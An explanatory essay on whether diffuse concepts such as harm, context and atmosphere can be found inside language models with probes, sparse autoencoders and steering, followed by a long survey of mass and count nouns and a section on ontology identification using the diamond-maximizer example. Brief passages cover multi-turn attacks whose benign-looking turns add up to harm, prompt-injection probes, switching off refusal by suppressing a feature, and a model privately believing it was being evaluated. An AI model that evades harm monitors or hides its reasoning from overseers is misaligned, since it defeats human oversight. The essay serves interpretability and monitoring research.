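# Can concepts without clear boundaries, such as harm, context and atmosphere, be located inside AI models?

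## What does it mean to locate a concept, and why might boundaries matter?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from what happens inside it. Part of this work is looking for the concepts a network uses, such as cat, election or the Golden Gate Bridge. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this conceptual interpretability. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, broke the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet down into millions of components. The field's best-known find is one of these components, which responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responds to pictures of it.

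Now suppose somebody wants to find, inside the same kind of model, a representation of the current conversation becoming harmful. The bridge has a name, a place and edges, and a reader can usually point to the words that mention it. But a conversation can turn harmful without containing a single harmful sentence. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied conversations whose individual turns may each look benign. They found that harm was generally easier to read from three models' internal states late in a conversation than early, and with the full history than without it. This kind of harm is a diffuse concept, one that lacks the boundaries an object has.

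"The Golden Gate Bridge" expresses a concept, while "this conversation is becoming harmful" expresses a proposition, which can be true or false. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the concept of harm in a model therefore falls short of finding the judgement that something is harmful. Most current tools find concepts at best, so the fair comparison is between the concept of harm and the concept of the bridge.

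### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations to lay readers as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Chalmers puts the length at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token. Layers also pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last word of a conversation can contain traces of everything before it.

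A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions in this space, and that the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present. There is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent many concepts this way. The strong form, that they represent everything this way, is much more doubtful. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that temperature, age and colour lie along curved shapes inside Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

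Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an imaginary network whose activations have only two numbers, and let its direction for harm be (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one. A token has the activation (3, 4). To find how far it lies along the direction (its projection), multiply the matching entries and add:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

A token at (4, −3) gets 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Its activation is as long as the first, but it is at right angles to the harm direction. A token at (11, −2) gets 5, the same as the token at (3, 4), even though their activations are very different, because a projection keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the harm direction.

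A probe is a small classifier that turns such a projection into a yes-or-no label. Researchers train it on activations from labelled examples. The simplest probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus an offset, and a result above zero indicates the undesired property, either harmfulness or dishonesty. With the weights (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −2, the token at (3, 4) scores 3 and counts as harmful, while the token at (4, −3) scores −2 and does not. Researchers can also find a direction without training a classifier. Husieva and Alvarez took the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign examples.

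Steering changes the activation. Adding three units of the harm direction to (4, −3) gives (5.8, −0.6), whose projection onto that direction is 3. The network continues computing from the altered activation, and researchers check whether its output shifts in the way they would expect from the concept. In *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration by Anthropic in May 2024, staff turned up the component for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge.

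Training a probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns from the activations alone. Each item, or SAE latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input. In the common version, training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total of the strengths. Suppose the dictionary for the imaginary network holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild (3, 4) as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or as 5 of the third alone. Training favours using the third alone because the total strength is lower. If activations often fall along (0.6, 0.8), training will tend to give that direction its own item, and a person or another model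 can then name the item from the texts on which it is active.

Real dictionaries have far more items than the activations have dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of directions nearly at right angles to one another. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million items. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary may fail to capture as much as 35%.

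### Three senses of "located"

When researchers report finding a concept in a model, they may mean that a probe can decode it from the activations. This is the weakest sense of finding a concept, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes for instructions that attackers hide in material an AI agent reads. On the standard evaluation, position in the conversation and text length alone scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Harm probes have a similar weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

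Kale and Vishwanath eliminated most of their probes' false alarms by changing only the training data. They added harmless text in the format of an injection, and in the applications the training data covered, the probes then flagged 3–16% of such text, down from 92–98%. The activations already held the information the probes needed, but the original training data lacked examples showing where the concept stops. Anybody can supply such examples for the bridge, but for harm, whoever writes the training set has to decide where the line goes, and the probe will reflect that decision.

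A stronger sense of "located" is that an unsupervised tool isolates the concept. The SAE learned an item for the Golden Gate Bridge because it helped to rebuild the model's activations, without anyone telling the SAE to look for a bridge. Templeton and colleagues set two tests for whether an item's name is right: when the item is active, the concept should be reliably present in the text, and changing the item should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The bridge item passed the first test at high strengths. At lower strengths it responded to other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments, so even a concept with clear boundaries was represented by an item with blurred ones. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time the item is active the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that naming items after their strongest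 examples gives a false sense of security.

A concept is located in the strongest sense when it passes the second of those tests, meaning that changing its representation changes behaviour as the concept predicts. Chalmers cites an experiment with a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read from the network's activations which tiles were on which squares. When they altered an activation so that it encoded a white tile on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The intervention shows that the network uses information about the board, whereas a probe alone shows only that the information is present.

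A concept can be located in the third sense without the second. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama smoothly along its curves, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, although the SAEs they examined broke such curves into fragments. Which kind of evidence counts most also depends on the concept. On Chalmers's account, correlation with the world is a good guide to what a perceptual state represents but a poorer one for abstract concepts such as democracy. For those, the state's effects are a better guide, though they often don't fully determine what it represents. Harm is more like democracy than like an edge in a picture, so a probe for harm needs support from steering more than most probes do.

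### Four ways to lack a boundary

A concept can fail to be bridge-like in at least four ways. Soup is stuff-like, since half a bowl of soup is still soup and so are two bowls poured into one pot, though a portion as small as a cube of carrot may not be. Quarrels lack stable units. If a couple argue on and off all evening, nothing determines whether they had one quarrel or five. "Tall" is vague because there are people it neither clearly fits nor clearly fails to fit. Checkmate is non-local because it depends on how the pieces are placed relative to one another, so it can't be seen from any single square.

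The four properties do not always occur together. Checkmate is non-local, but it is sharply defined, and a chess club can count the checkmates in a season. "Tall" is vague, but it applies to people, who can be counted. "Quarrel" lacks stable units without being stuff-like, because a part of a quarrel, such as a single shrug, need not be a quarrel.

This distinction matters because a tool that can handle one property may not handle another. Vagueness should cause little trouble when a concept is represented as a direction in activation space, because projections onto the direction vary by degree and borderline cases can fall in the middle of the range. Non-locality is a problem for a tool that takes activations one token at a time, because the tool depends on the network having already gathered the relevant information at some token. Harm seems to be diffuse in several ways at once, so calling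 it "fuzzy" doesn't explain why a tool misses it.

### Countable carriers, uncountable contents

A thermometer gives a single reading, but that doesn't mean warmth comes in units. The reading is the carrier, which does the representing, and temperature is the content, which is what the reading represents. Chalmers makes the same distinction when he defines representations as internal entities that stand for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. He allows that even a thermostat may represent the temperature.

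A representation inside a model can differ in almost any respect from the concept it represents. A single SAE latent, which has one activation strength on each token, could represent a concept that doesn't divide into discrete units. Conversely, Bhalla and colleagues found the days of the week, which are discrete, on a continuous loop in Llama's activations.

An SAE returns a list of separate items, and harm is not a separate item, but it doesn't therefore follow that an SAE cannot find harm. By the same reasoning, a thermometer could not measure heat. To establish that a tool works badly on diffuse concepts, one has to show either that networks tend to carry these concepts in a form the tool handles poorly, or that the people who train and test the tool need sharper examples than such concepts can provide.

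### The suspicion, and what depends on it

There are reasons to suspect both. SAEs represent each activation with only a few items, and *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, notes that this often yields items that capture "atomic concepts". Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design builds in an assumption about how concepts lie in the space of activations, and they show that SAEs miss concepts that don't fit that assumption. However, their experiments vary the geometry of the carriers and don't show whether diffuse contents tend to have the geometries an SAE would miss.

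Preliminary work at Anthropic hints that a model's assessment of harm might be assembled across many layers. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers could largely switch off one kind of refusal by suppressing a single dictionary item for refusing, but suppressing an item for detecting harm did not reliably have the same effect. Assembly across layers is one of several explanations they offer.

The demand for clear-cut examples is easier to document. The harm probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) learn from one yes-or-no label for a whole exchange, but must then give a score at every token before the exchange is over. Templeton and colleagues note that it is hard to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a text. Their earlier work dealt with this by concentrating on cases such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, where the tokens themselves show whether the concept is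 present. They chose the Golden Gate Bridge, along with a few other examples, because it was straightforward to interpret. Such concepts will fill the list of successes whether or not the tools find them more easily, because researchers can check them.

Changes to the method can help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an exchange in which a model answered a number puzzle wrongly. A standard SAE, which works token by token, returned mostly items for digits and arithmetic, while an SAE trained on the average activation of a whole turn returned an item for incorrect answers to number puzzles. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) moved further from the dictionary format by training a system that describes activations in sentences. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release,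 these descriptions turned up cases where the model held an unstated belief about its situation as a whole, namely that it was being evaluated.

Developers increasingly want to use such tools for oversight. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so checks on written reasoning may catch less and monitors that inspect activations become more urgent. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" or which contextual factors drove its decision. If the tools work better on bounded concepts, a monitor might flag the name of a weapon in a history lesson but miss a conversation that drifts, over twenty harmless-looking messages, towards helping someone build one.

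## How do things differ from stuff, and which are harm, context and atmosphere?

Linguists and philosophers have worked out precise tests for two of the four ways to lack a boundary, being stuff-like and lacking stable units. They wanted to explain the difference between things, which people count, and stuff, which people measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012) gives the example of a child who destroys her sandcastle, leaving the world with one fewer thing but no less sand. In English, count nouns such as "chair" have a plural and combine with numbers, so a shop can sell three chairs. Mass nouns such as "sand" normally do neither, so the shop sells sand by the bag.

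### Parts, sums and three tests

Mereology is the logic of parts and wholes. Its basic relation, x ⊑ y, means that x is part of y. Sutton's seminar slides, *Topics in Mereological Semantics and Genericity* (2024), give three rules for this relation: everything is part of itself, a part of a part is part of the whole, and two things that are parts of each other are the same thing. A proper part, x ⊏ y, is a part that is not the whole, such as the leg of a chair.

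The sum of x and y, written x ⊔ y, is what the two make up together. They need not touch or have anything to do with each other. Sutton's example is the sum of Angela Merkel and the Moon, which probably isn't an individual object. A world of twenty particles without parts contains up to 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 sums, if each particle counts as a sum. Mereology therefore doesn't determine which sums are worth counting. We need a concept for that, and concepts differ in how they behave when their instances are joined or divided.

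Let P(x) mean that the concept P is true of x.

- P is **cumulative** if P(x) and P(y) imply P(x ⊔ y). Water and more water are together water, but two chairs are not a chair.
- P is **divisive** if P(x) and y ⊏ x imply P(y). Half the water in a glass is water, but half a chair is not a chair.
- P is **quantized** if P(x) and P(y) imply that x is not a proper part of y. No proper part of a chair is a chair, so somebody counting chairs never counts a whole and then its part.

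The first two definitions follow *On the Semantics and the Ontology of the Mass‐Count Distinction* (Moltmann, 2025), and the third comes from the linguist Manfred Krifka via Sutton. Divisive and quantized are opposite extremes, and a concept can fall between them. Cutting a rope in two produces two ropes, but a single fibre is not a rope. "Rope" is true of some of a rope's parts but not others, so it is neither divisive nor quantized.

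Plurals show that cumulativity alone does not make something stuff. Suppose a room contains three chairs, a, b and c. "Chair" is true of each of them. On an analysis by the linguist Godehard Link, "chairs" is true of a, b and c and also of every sum of them: a ⊔ b, a ⊔ c, b ⊔ c and a ⊔ b ⊔ c. (The plural can cover a single thing, since a parent of one child can answer the question "How many children do you have?") Chairs added to chairs are still chairs, so "chairs" is cumulative, just as "water" is.

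### Quine's and Link's accounts

Willard Van Orman Quine, whose *Word and Object* (1960) shaped the modern debate, held that the meaning of a count noun includes a way of dividing what it refers to into individual things. Someone who has learned "apple" knows both what is apple and where one apple stops and the next begins. The meaning of "water" includes no such division, so we need words such as "pool" and "glassful" to divide water into units.

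The philosopher Henry Laycock thinks Quine's test draws the line in the wrong place. According to *Mass nouns, count nouns and non-count nouns*, an encyclopedia article that sets out Laycock's view, "apples" doesn't divide what it refers to either, because nobody learns how much counts as some apples and how much as some more apples. The test therefore separates singular nouns from all the rest, which puts "water" and "apples" in the same group. The two words still differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if there are peppercorns in the sauce, there is at least one peppercorn in it. If there is wine in the sauce, it doesn't follow that there is at least one wine.

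Link formalized this difference in 1983. In his theory, count nouns and mass nouns refer to separate domains, each with its own part relation. The domain for count nouns has atoms, which are single individuals such as a tree, and the domain for mass nouns need not have any. Moltmann explains that with only one part relation, a branch would be part of "the trees" in the same sense as each tree is, and counting the trees would give the wrong number. But "shoes" and "footwear" can describe the same items, and if they refer to different domains, it is hard to say what they have in common. Zamparelli, in *Countability Shifts and Abstract Nouns*, attributes this objection to the linguist Gennaro Chierchia.

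Quine also believed that children have no notion of an object until they learn the grammar of counting, but later experiments contradict this. Chierchia's *Mass Nouns, Vagueness and Semantic Variation* cites work by the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, who found that infants only a few months old expect objects, but not substances, to have boundaries and move as wholes. Two-year-olds apply a new word for a solid object to other objects of that kind, whatever they are made from, and a new word for a substance to more of the same material, whatever its shape. Children therefore distinguish things from stuff before they learn the grammar, but this doesn't settle how accurately grammar reflects the distinction.

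### The smallest amount of water

A hydrogen atom is part of the water in a glass, but it is not water, so strictly speaking water is not divisive. Linguists call this the minimal-parts problem. In Moltmann's version, even a single H₂O molecule does not count as water. Some linguists drop divisiveness and define mass nouns by cumulativity alone, although plurals are cumulative too. Others, such as Harry Bunt, say that divisiveness describes how people perceive or talk about water, whatever water is really like. A more modest reply is that stuff-like concepts are divisive only down to some grain.

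It is often unclear how small a piece of stuff can be and still count as that stuff. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear whether half a blueberry with some gluten attached is fruit cake. Chierchia builds a theory of mass nouns on this kind of unclarity. The theory starts from the idea that when people count with a noun, they count the smallest things the noun is true of, which for "cats" are single cats. "Cat" is vague, since nobody can say exactly when an embryo becomes a cat. But many animals are clearly single cats however we settle such cases, and Chierchia calls these stable atoms.

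The smallest amount that counts as rice depends on the standard in use. If a child says she has finished her rice, a parent wouldn't normally object that one grain is left, so by that standard one grain is too little to be rice. For other purposes a grain is rice, and then so is half a grain. When people say there is rice in a cake, they may even mean rice flour. No amount is the smallest on every standard. Chierchia formalizes this with supervaluation, a method that counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on every way of making its vague words precise. A stable atom of P is something that is a smallest P on every such way. Rice has no stable atoms, so a person told to count rice doesn't know what to count, although they can weigh it.

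This explains how "cat" can be vague while cats have stable units. It is unclear whether some animals are cats, but many clear cases remain to be counted. With "rice", the smallest cases are themselves unclear, so the vagueness affects every candidate for a unit. Chierchia restricts the theory to concrete nouns, and even among those, things other than vagueness can disrupt counting.

### One fence or four?

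The linguist Susan Rothstein gives the example of a square field with fencing along all four sides. How many fences it has depends on the context. There is one if the question is what encloses the field, and there are four if each side counts separately. Sutton adds that somebody could also count two, by pairing the sides. But nobody may count five, the four sides and the whole, because that would count the same fencing twice. Once people have settled on a standard, no fence is part of another, so "fence" is quantized relative to that standard. What counts as one fence changes with the standard and doesn't depend on how small a piece of fence can be.

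Sutton and Filip, in *A Probabilistic, Mereological Account of the Mass/Count Distinction*, combine two ideas about how a noun's meaning can depend on context. Context can change the smallest amount the noun applies to, as with rice, or what counts as one, as with fences. They argue that both kinds of dependence create a conflict between two pressures on a language, which they call individuation and reliability. Individuation makes a noun more informative because its meaning settles what counts as one. Reliability makes a noun easier to learn and use because the same rule works on every occasion.

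One rule satisfies both pressures for "cat", but furniture is harder. A vanity table counts as a piece of furniture, and in another setting so does the mirror that forms part of it, but they shouldn't count as two pieces when they stand together. A language can let the standard vary with the occasion, which gives a count noun like Finnish *huonekalut*, or drop the requirement for a single standard, which gives a mass noun like English "furniture".

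The account predicts where languages should disagree. Almost everywhere, cats and chairs get count nouns and mud and air get mass nouns, but usage varies in between. Lentils are countable in English and German but not in Czech or Bulgarian, and English has both "fences" and "fencing". Sutton and Filip give examples from a handful of mostly European languages rather than a systematic survey, but these do show that the variation clusters around concepts for which a unit is available but not compulsory.

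### Counting furniture

"Furniture" poses another problem for Quine. It is a mass noun by every grammatical test, but it applies to tables and chairs, which can be counted. Defenders of Quine replied that the word makes people think of the tables and chairs as an undivided mass. Barner and Snedeker (2005), in *Quantity judgments and individuation*, tested this by asking participants to judge who had more.

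In the first experiment, 16 Harvard students and 16 four-year-olds saw two characters, one with a single large object and the other with three small objects of the same kind but less material in total. The students always chose the character with three objects for count nouns such as "shoes", and never did for substances such as ketchup and toothpaste. For "furniture", "jewelry" and similar words, they went by number 97% of the time. If these words made people think of an undivided mass, the answers should have followed the pattern for ketchup. The children answered similarly, going by number 89% of the time for count nouns, 95% for words like "furniture" and 9% for substances.

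Participants who saw only chairs might have silently replaced "furniture" with "chairs". To rule this out, the second experiment compared a large table and chair with three tiny tables and three tiny chairs. Adults still judged by number 98% of the time, and children 92%.

The third experiment used "string", "stone", "paper" and "chocolate", which can each be a mass or a count noun. Half of the participants heard them as count nouns ("Who has more stones?") and half as mass nouns ("Who has more stone?"), with the same pictures or objects in front of them. Adults judged by number 97% of the time when they heard count nouns and 3% of the time when they heard mass nouns. Children did so 95% and 25% of the time.

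These were small groups of English speakers, but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. Barner and Snedeker conclude that a speaker who uses a noun with count grammar must be referring to individual things, whereas mass grammar leaves open whether they are. They suggest that a mass noun like "furniture" refers to individual things because of a feature of the word itself. Knowing that the world contains separate pieces can't be enough, because the participants who heard "stone" could see separate stones and ignored their number.

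An anonymous reviewer raised another case, in which someone loading a cannon with silverware prefers the heavier pile to the one with more pieces. Barner and Snedeker answer that this person is comparing the silverware as ammunition rather than as silverware. That is reasonable for silverware, which has an ordinary purpose, but it would help less with a concept that people use for many purposes, none of which is the normal one.

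### How far grammar is a guide to what exists

Chierchia holds that in every language the basic words for substances, such as blood and air, behave as mass nouns. Yudja, a Tupi language, may be an exception. Its speakers can combine the number three directly with the word for blood to mean three drops of blood, though Sutton notes that linguists still dispute how to analyse such cases. The reverse inference, from mass noun to substance, is less reliable, because some mass nouns, such as "furniture", refer to separate objects.

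Count nouns don't always stand for things with clear limits either. Part of a sequence may be a sequence, and part of an entity is an entity. Moltmann uses such nouns to argue against the view that a thing is countable only if it contains no smaller thing of the same kind. If one line contains another, for example, there are still two lines.

A rival view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that count nouns describe integrated wholes. The philosopher Peter Simons defines a whole as integrated by a relation, such as contact or kinship, if chains of that relation link all its members to one another and to nothing outside. A family is integrated by kinship, for instance, and an unbroken fence by contact. Moltmann finds that this view fails too. "The wine John drank" and "the portion of wine John drank" refer to the same liquid, equally integrated in both cases, but only the portion counts as one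 thing. The word "portion" adds unity without describing any boundary in the wine.

Moltmann considers several explanations and doesn't settle on one. Unity might be a basic feature that some entities have and others lack, in which case the wine and the portion are two entities in the same place. Or unity might belong to the perspective from which people describe a single entity. On a more radical view, language imposes unity on reality. On all of these views, language can supply a unit even when the ordinary conditions for being a separate object don't.

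Laycock draws the more deflationary conclusion that the contrast between count nouns and other nouns is between two ways of specifying a quantity, counting and measuring. Only counting gives a unique answer. A carton holds a definite number of eggs, but the cotton in a warehouse can be measured in tons, cubic metres or bales. Clothing comes in pieces, yet it makes little sense to ask whether a winter coat is the same amount of clothing as a nylon stocking. Barner and Snedeker's participants did compare clothing by number when all the pieces on each side were alike or nearly so, which is probably the case where Laycock's question poses the least difficulty.

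Laycock does allow that some differences in the world lie behind the grammar. The meaning of "furniture" includes that it consists of pieces, and the meaning of "sand" includes that it consists of grains, though sand ground finer is still sand. "Wine" doesn't imply any pieces. The grammar of a noun is therefore a clue to whether its concept has units, but to find out, one has to look at what happens when instances of the concept are joined and divided.

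### Nouns for what nobody can touch

Most of this work concerns water, rice and chairs, and it is not obvious that the findings apply to abstract nouns. Zamparelli and Graham Katz studied thousands of nouns in a 2.7-billion-word collection of English web pages. How often a noun appeared with mass grammar was almost unrelated to how often it appeared with count grammar (the correlation was −0.028). Many nouns are commonly used both ways, and most of those are abstract: "activity", "change", "control", "crime".

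The mass use of such a noun often refers to a general condition or kind of activity, as in "crime is falling", while the count use refers to particular events or results, as in "three crimes". Zamparelli also examined a lexicon in which people had classified 10,667 senses of English nouns. In that lexicon, 165 senses could be mass or count without the count use simply meaning a variety ("three wines") or a serving ("three beers"). Of these, 43% had one of the abstract endings *-ity*, *-ness* or *-tion*, compared with 6% of the senses that were only count.

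Abstract mass nouns seem to be cumulative. Zamparelli takes an example from the linguist David Nicolas, in which John's beauty and Lucy's beauty can together be more beauty than Ted can handle. Divisiveness is harder to test because sentences about part of an abstract quality often sound forced, but a visitor can say that she saw only part of the beauty of Paris. Adding water to water gives a larger amount, but Zamparelli observes that adding chaos to chaos gives a higher degree of chaos. The linguist Lucia Tovena describes a class of nouns, such as courage, for qualities that can grow more intense without taking up more space or time.

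Counting abstract things depends on context even more than counting fences does. Sutton notes that if Alex says Biden will win and serve a full term, that can count as one statement or two. People find counting easier when they can tie each item to something they already know how to count. For example, two statements with the same content are easy to count if Alex made them on different days. Counting two beliefs with the same content is odd if both are Alex's, but fine if one is Alex's and the other is Billie's.

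### Profiles of harm, context and atmosphere

The table shows the results of applying the tests to three concrete concepts and to harm, context and atmosphere. The last four rows cover the four ways a concept can lack a boundary. The entries for the three abstract concepts are based on ordinary examples, not experiments, and some are disputable.

| | Chair | Water | Furniture | Harm | Context | Atmosphere |
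|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in English | count | mass | mass | both | mostly count | both |
| Cumulative | no | yes | yes | yes | yes, for a given remark | mostly |
| Divisive | no | down to tiny amounts | down to single pieces | no | partly | often, down to a few sentences |
| Quantized | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Stuff-like** | no | yes | only as plurals are | no | partly | mostly |
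| **Without stable units** | no | yes | rarely | yes | yes | yes |
| **Vague** | a little | a little | a little | yes | yes | yes |
| **Non-local in a text** | no | no | no | often | usually | for single words |

Harm, context and atmosphere are all vague and lack stable units, but only atmosphere is much like water. Furniture is stuff-like in a thin sense, since part of a roomful of furniture is still furniture until one gets down to a single chair. The same is true of "chairs". Something can therefore be stuff-like and still have good units, and it can also lack units without being stuff-like, as harm and quarrels do.

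**Harm.** English uses "harm" both as a mass noun ("much harm") and as a count noun ("the harms of smoking"). The mass noun seems cumulative, meaning that harm added to harm is still harm, as when a flood harms both a farm and a shop. The adjective "harmful" is not cumulative. Atropine is a poison, but doctors inject it to treat poisoning by nerve agents, so adding one harmful substance to another can leave the patient better off. This matters when researchers label texts "harmful", because two harmful texts combined need not make a harmful text.

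Harm is not divisive. Suppose that a fire destroys both copies of an unpublished novel. The author has lost years of work, but if only one copy had burned, the author would have lost only some paper. The loss is serious because the two halves occur together, not because each half is too small to be serious alone, as a molecule is too small to be water. Other harms do divide, such as a day's toothache, every hour of which is bad for the sufferer. The toothache also shows that harm is not quantized, since the first hour is a harm inside a larger one. Like "rope", "harm" applies to some parts of the things it describes and not to others.

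The number of harms in a burglary depends on how they are counted. Suppose a couple lose their savings and both sleep badly for a month. That is one harm if we count by the act that caused it, two if we count by victim, and four if we count by victim and type of loss. Each count uses a different relation to group the damage into wholes, as Simons's definition allows, or a different anchor in Sutton's sense. A court may want the first count and a doctor the second. As with the fence, counting is easy once somebody has chosen a standard, but the facts of the burglary don't determine which standard to choose. Harm also has borderline cases, such as a mild insult, and it is difficult to use as a measure because "more harm" can mean that more people suffer or that the same people suffer more.

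Harm in a text is sometimes local, as when a single sentence makes a death threat. Other cases are more like the lost novel. Half of a recipe for a poison may be useless, and each turn of a conversation may look benign when the whole does not. A concept that is not divisive can still be local, since some parts may show it clearly. Harm is non-local when no small part shows it clearly.

**Context.** "Shoot her now" is an order to kill in one setting and an instruction to a photographer in another. The setting is the remark's context. This differs from a model's context window, which is the stretch of text the model can take in at once and has an exact length. Contexts sit inside one another. The paragraph around a sentence is a context for it, and so is the chapter around the paragraph. "Context" is therefore not quantized, and there is no settled answer to how many contexts a sentence has,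 even though the word is mostly a count noun (people do ask for "more context") and its grammar suggests separate items with edges. It is also vague, because relevance fades gradually with distance from the sentence.

A context is always the context of something, so "context" is a relational noun. Moltmann observes that relational count nouns, such as "target", can apply to things that have no unity of their own. A patch of fog can be a target without having an edge. "Context" seems to work the same way, so the fact that it has a plural is weak evidence that contexts have boundaries.

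The tests for joining and dividing make sense for context only if the remark stays the same. Two facts that help explain a remark are together context for it, so context is cumulative for a given remark. When context is divided, however, the parts do not always explain the remark on their own. A colleague's "good morning" is puzzling at midnight in Paris until one learns that she is writing from Tokyo. The hour in Paris and her location each explain little or nothing alone. Context is usually non-local for the same reason, which is that it depends on how a remark fits with its surroundings. A stage direction at the top of a page is an exception, because a few words there can establish that everything below is a play.

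**Atmosphere** is also both a count noun and a mass noun, since a pub can have "a tense atmosphere" or simply "atmosphere". The German philosopher Hermann Schmitz described feelings as atmospheres that fill a space without having surfaces or edges, which makes them more like stuff than things. The mood of a text is also more like stuff. Half of a gloomy chapter is usually gloomy, as are most of its paragraphs, and two gloomy chapters in a row usually make a gloomy stretch of the book. But a tense scene can contain a joke, and misery that goes on too long can become funny.

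Joining gloomy chapters makes a longer gloomy text but not necessarily a gloomier one, just as combining two cups of water at 40 degrees gives more water at 40 degrees. Atmosphere differs from chaos in Zamparelli's example, where adding more chaos increases the degree of chaos. Atmosphere also has no natural unit, so the number of moods in a novel depends on how large a change the reader counts as a new mood.

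Gernot Böhme, who made atmosphere a central concept of aesthetics, argued that it depends on both the surroundings and the person who senses them. If he is right, two readers can disagree about the mood of a page without either misreading it, and some of the vagueness of atmosphere comes from differences between readers.

Whether atmosphere is non-local depends on how much text is considered at once. The word "rain" may occur in a gloomy story or a comedy, so a single word rarely settles the mood, but a few sentences often do. A reader who opens a gloomy chapter in the middle will probably notice the gloom within a paragraph.

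## Does the search for an AI's ontology presuppose countable objects?

An AI system that learns its own model of the world may not divide the world into chairs, water and moods as people do. The model's ontology is the set of things, properties and states it contains. To give the system a goal, people have to find what in that ontology corresponds to the thing they care about. This problem is called ontology identification. In the standard example, the goal concerns only diamond, which avoids the complications of human values.

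### Making diamond countable

*Diamond maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, poses the problem of writing a program that would create as much diamond as is physically possible. A solution is allowed to assume an unrealistically large computer. The entry uses diamond because it has a precise physical definition, so any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

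"Diamond" is a mass noun here. The goal is an amount of material, and it hardly matters whether it comes as one huge stone or a billion small ones. Arbital defines the amount as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. Duration also matters, so a billion such atoms that last two years are worth as much as two billion that last one.

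The definition supplies a smallest case, which Chierchia thinks "rice" lacks. That case is a single atom, which qualifies only because of its neighbours, rather than a tiny diamond. Atoms on the surface of a stone have too few neighbours to qualify, so cutting a diamond in half exposes new surface and, by this definition, destroys a negligible amount of diamond. Weighing the stones would avoid this loss but wouldn't show which matter is diamond. Counting bonded atoms settles both what is diamond and how much of it there is.

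A goal like this is easy to write down if the AI's model has the right format. Suppose the model is a list of atoms that gives each atom's element number and the atoms bonded to it. The programmers can then tell the AI to count the carbon atoms (number 6) that are bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If the AI learns its own format, the hope is that its best model will sort the world into categories, that one of them (number 803,844, say) will be diamond, and that the programmers will know how to search the categories for it. In both cases, diamond is an item that a search of the model can return.

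### When atoms turn out not to be basic

Suppose that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics, and that every hypothesis their AI can consider is a universe of indivisible atoms. Physicists then run experiments whose results don't fit such a universe. The AI can't give up indivisible atoms, so its best remaining hypothesis may be that an enormous computer built from them is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer. It is hard to predict what it would do in our universe, where no carbon atom is of the kind its goal refers to.

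A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would carry on making diamond. It is hard to state a general rule for that step. An AI could need such a rule even without new physics. A practical AI would represent an aircraft as having wings when it works on lift, and as atoms only when it does chemistry, so its representation of diamond could change whenever it found a more efficient one.

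Moving a goal to a new ontology can also raise questions that never came up in the old one. An AI that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon for its purposes. Arbital's definition answers this in advance, but only because it was written with knowledge of isotopes. People face a harder question of the same kind when they ask how much chimpanzees matter, since a chimpanzee has some components of a human mind and lacks others.

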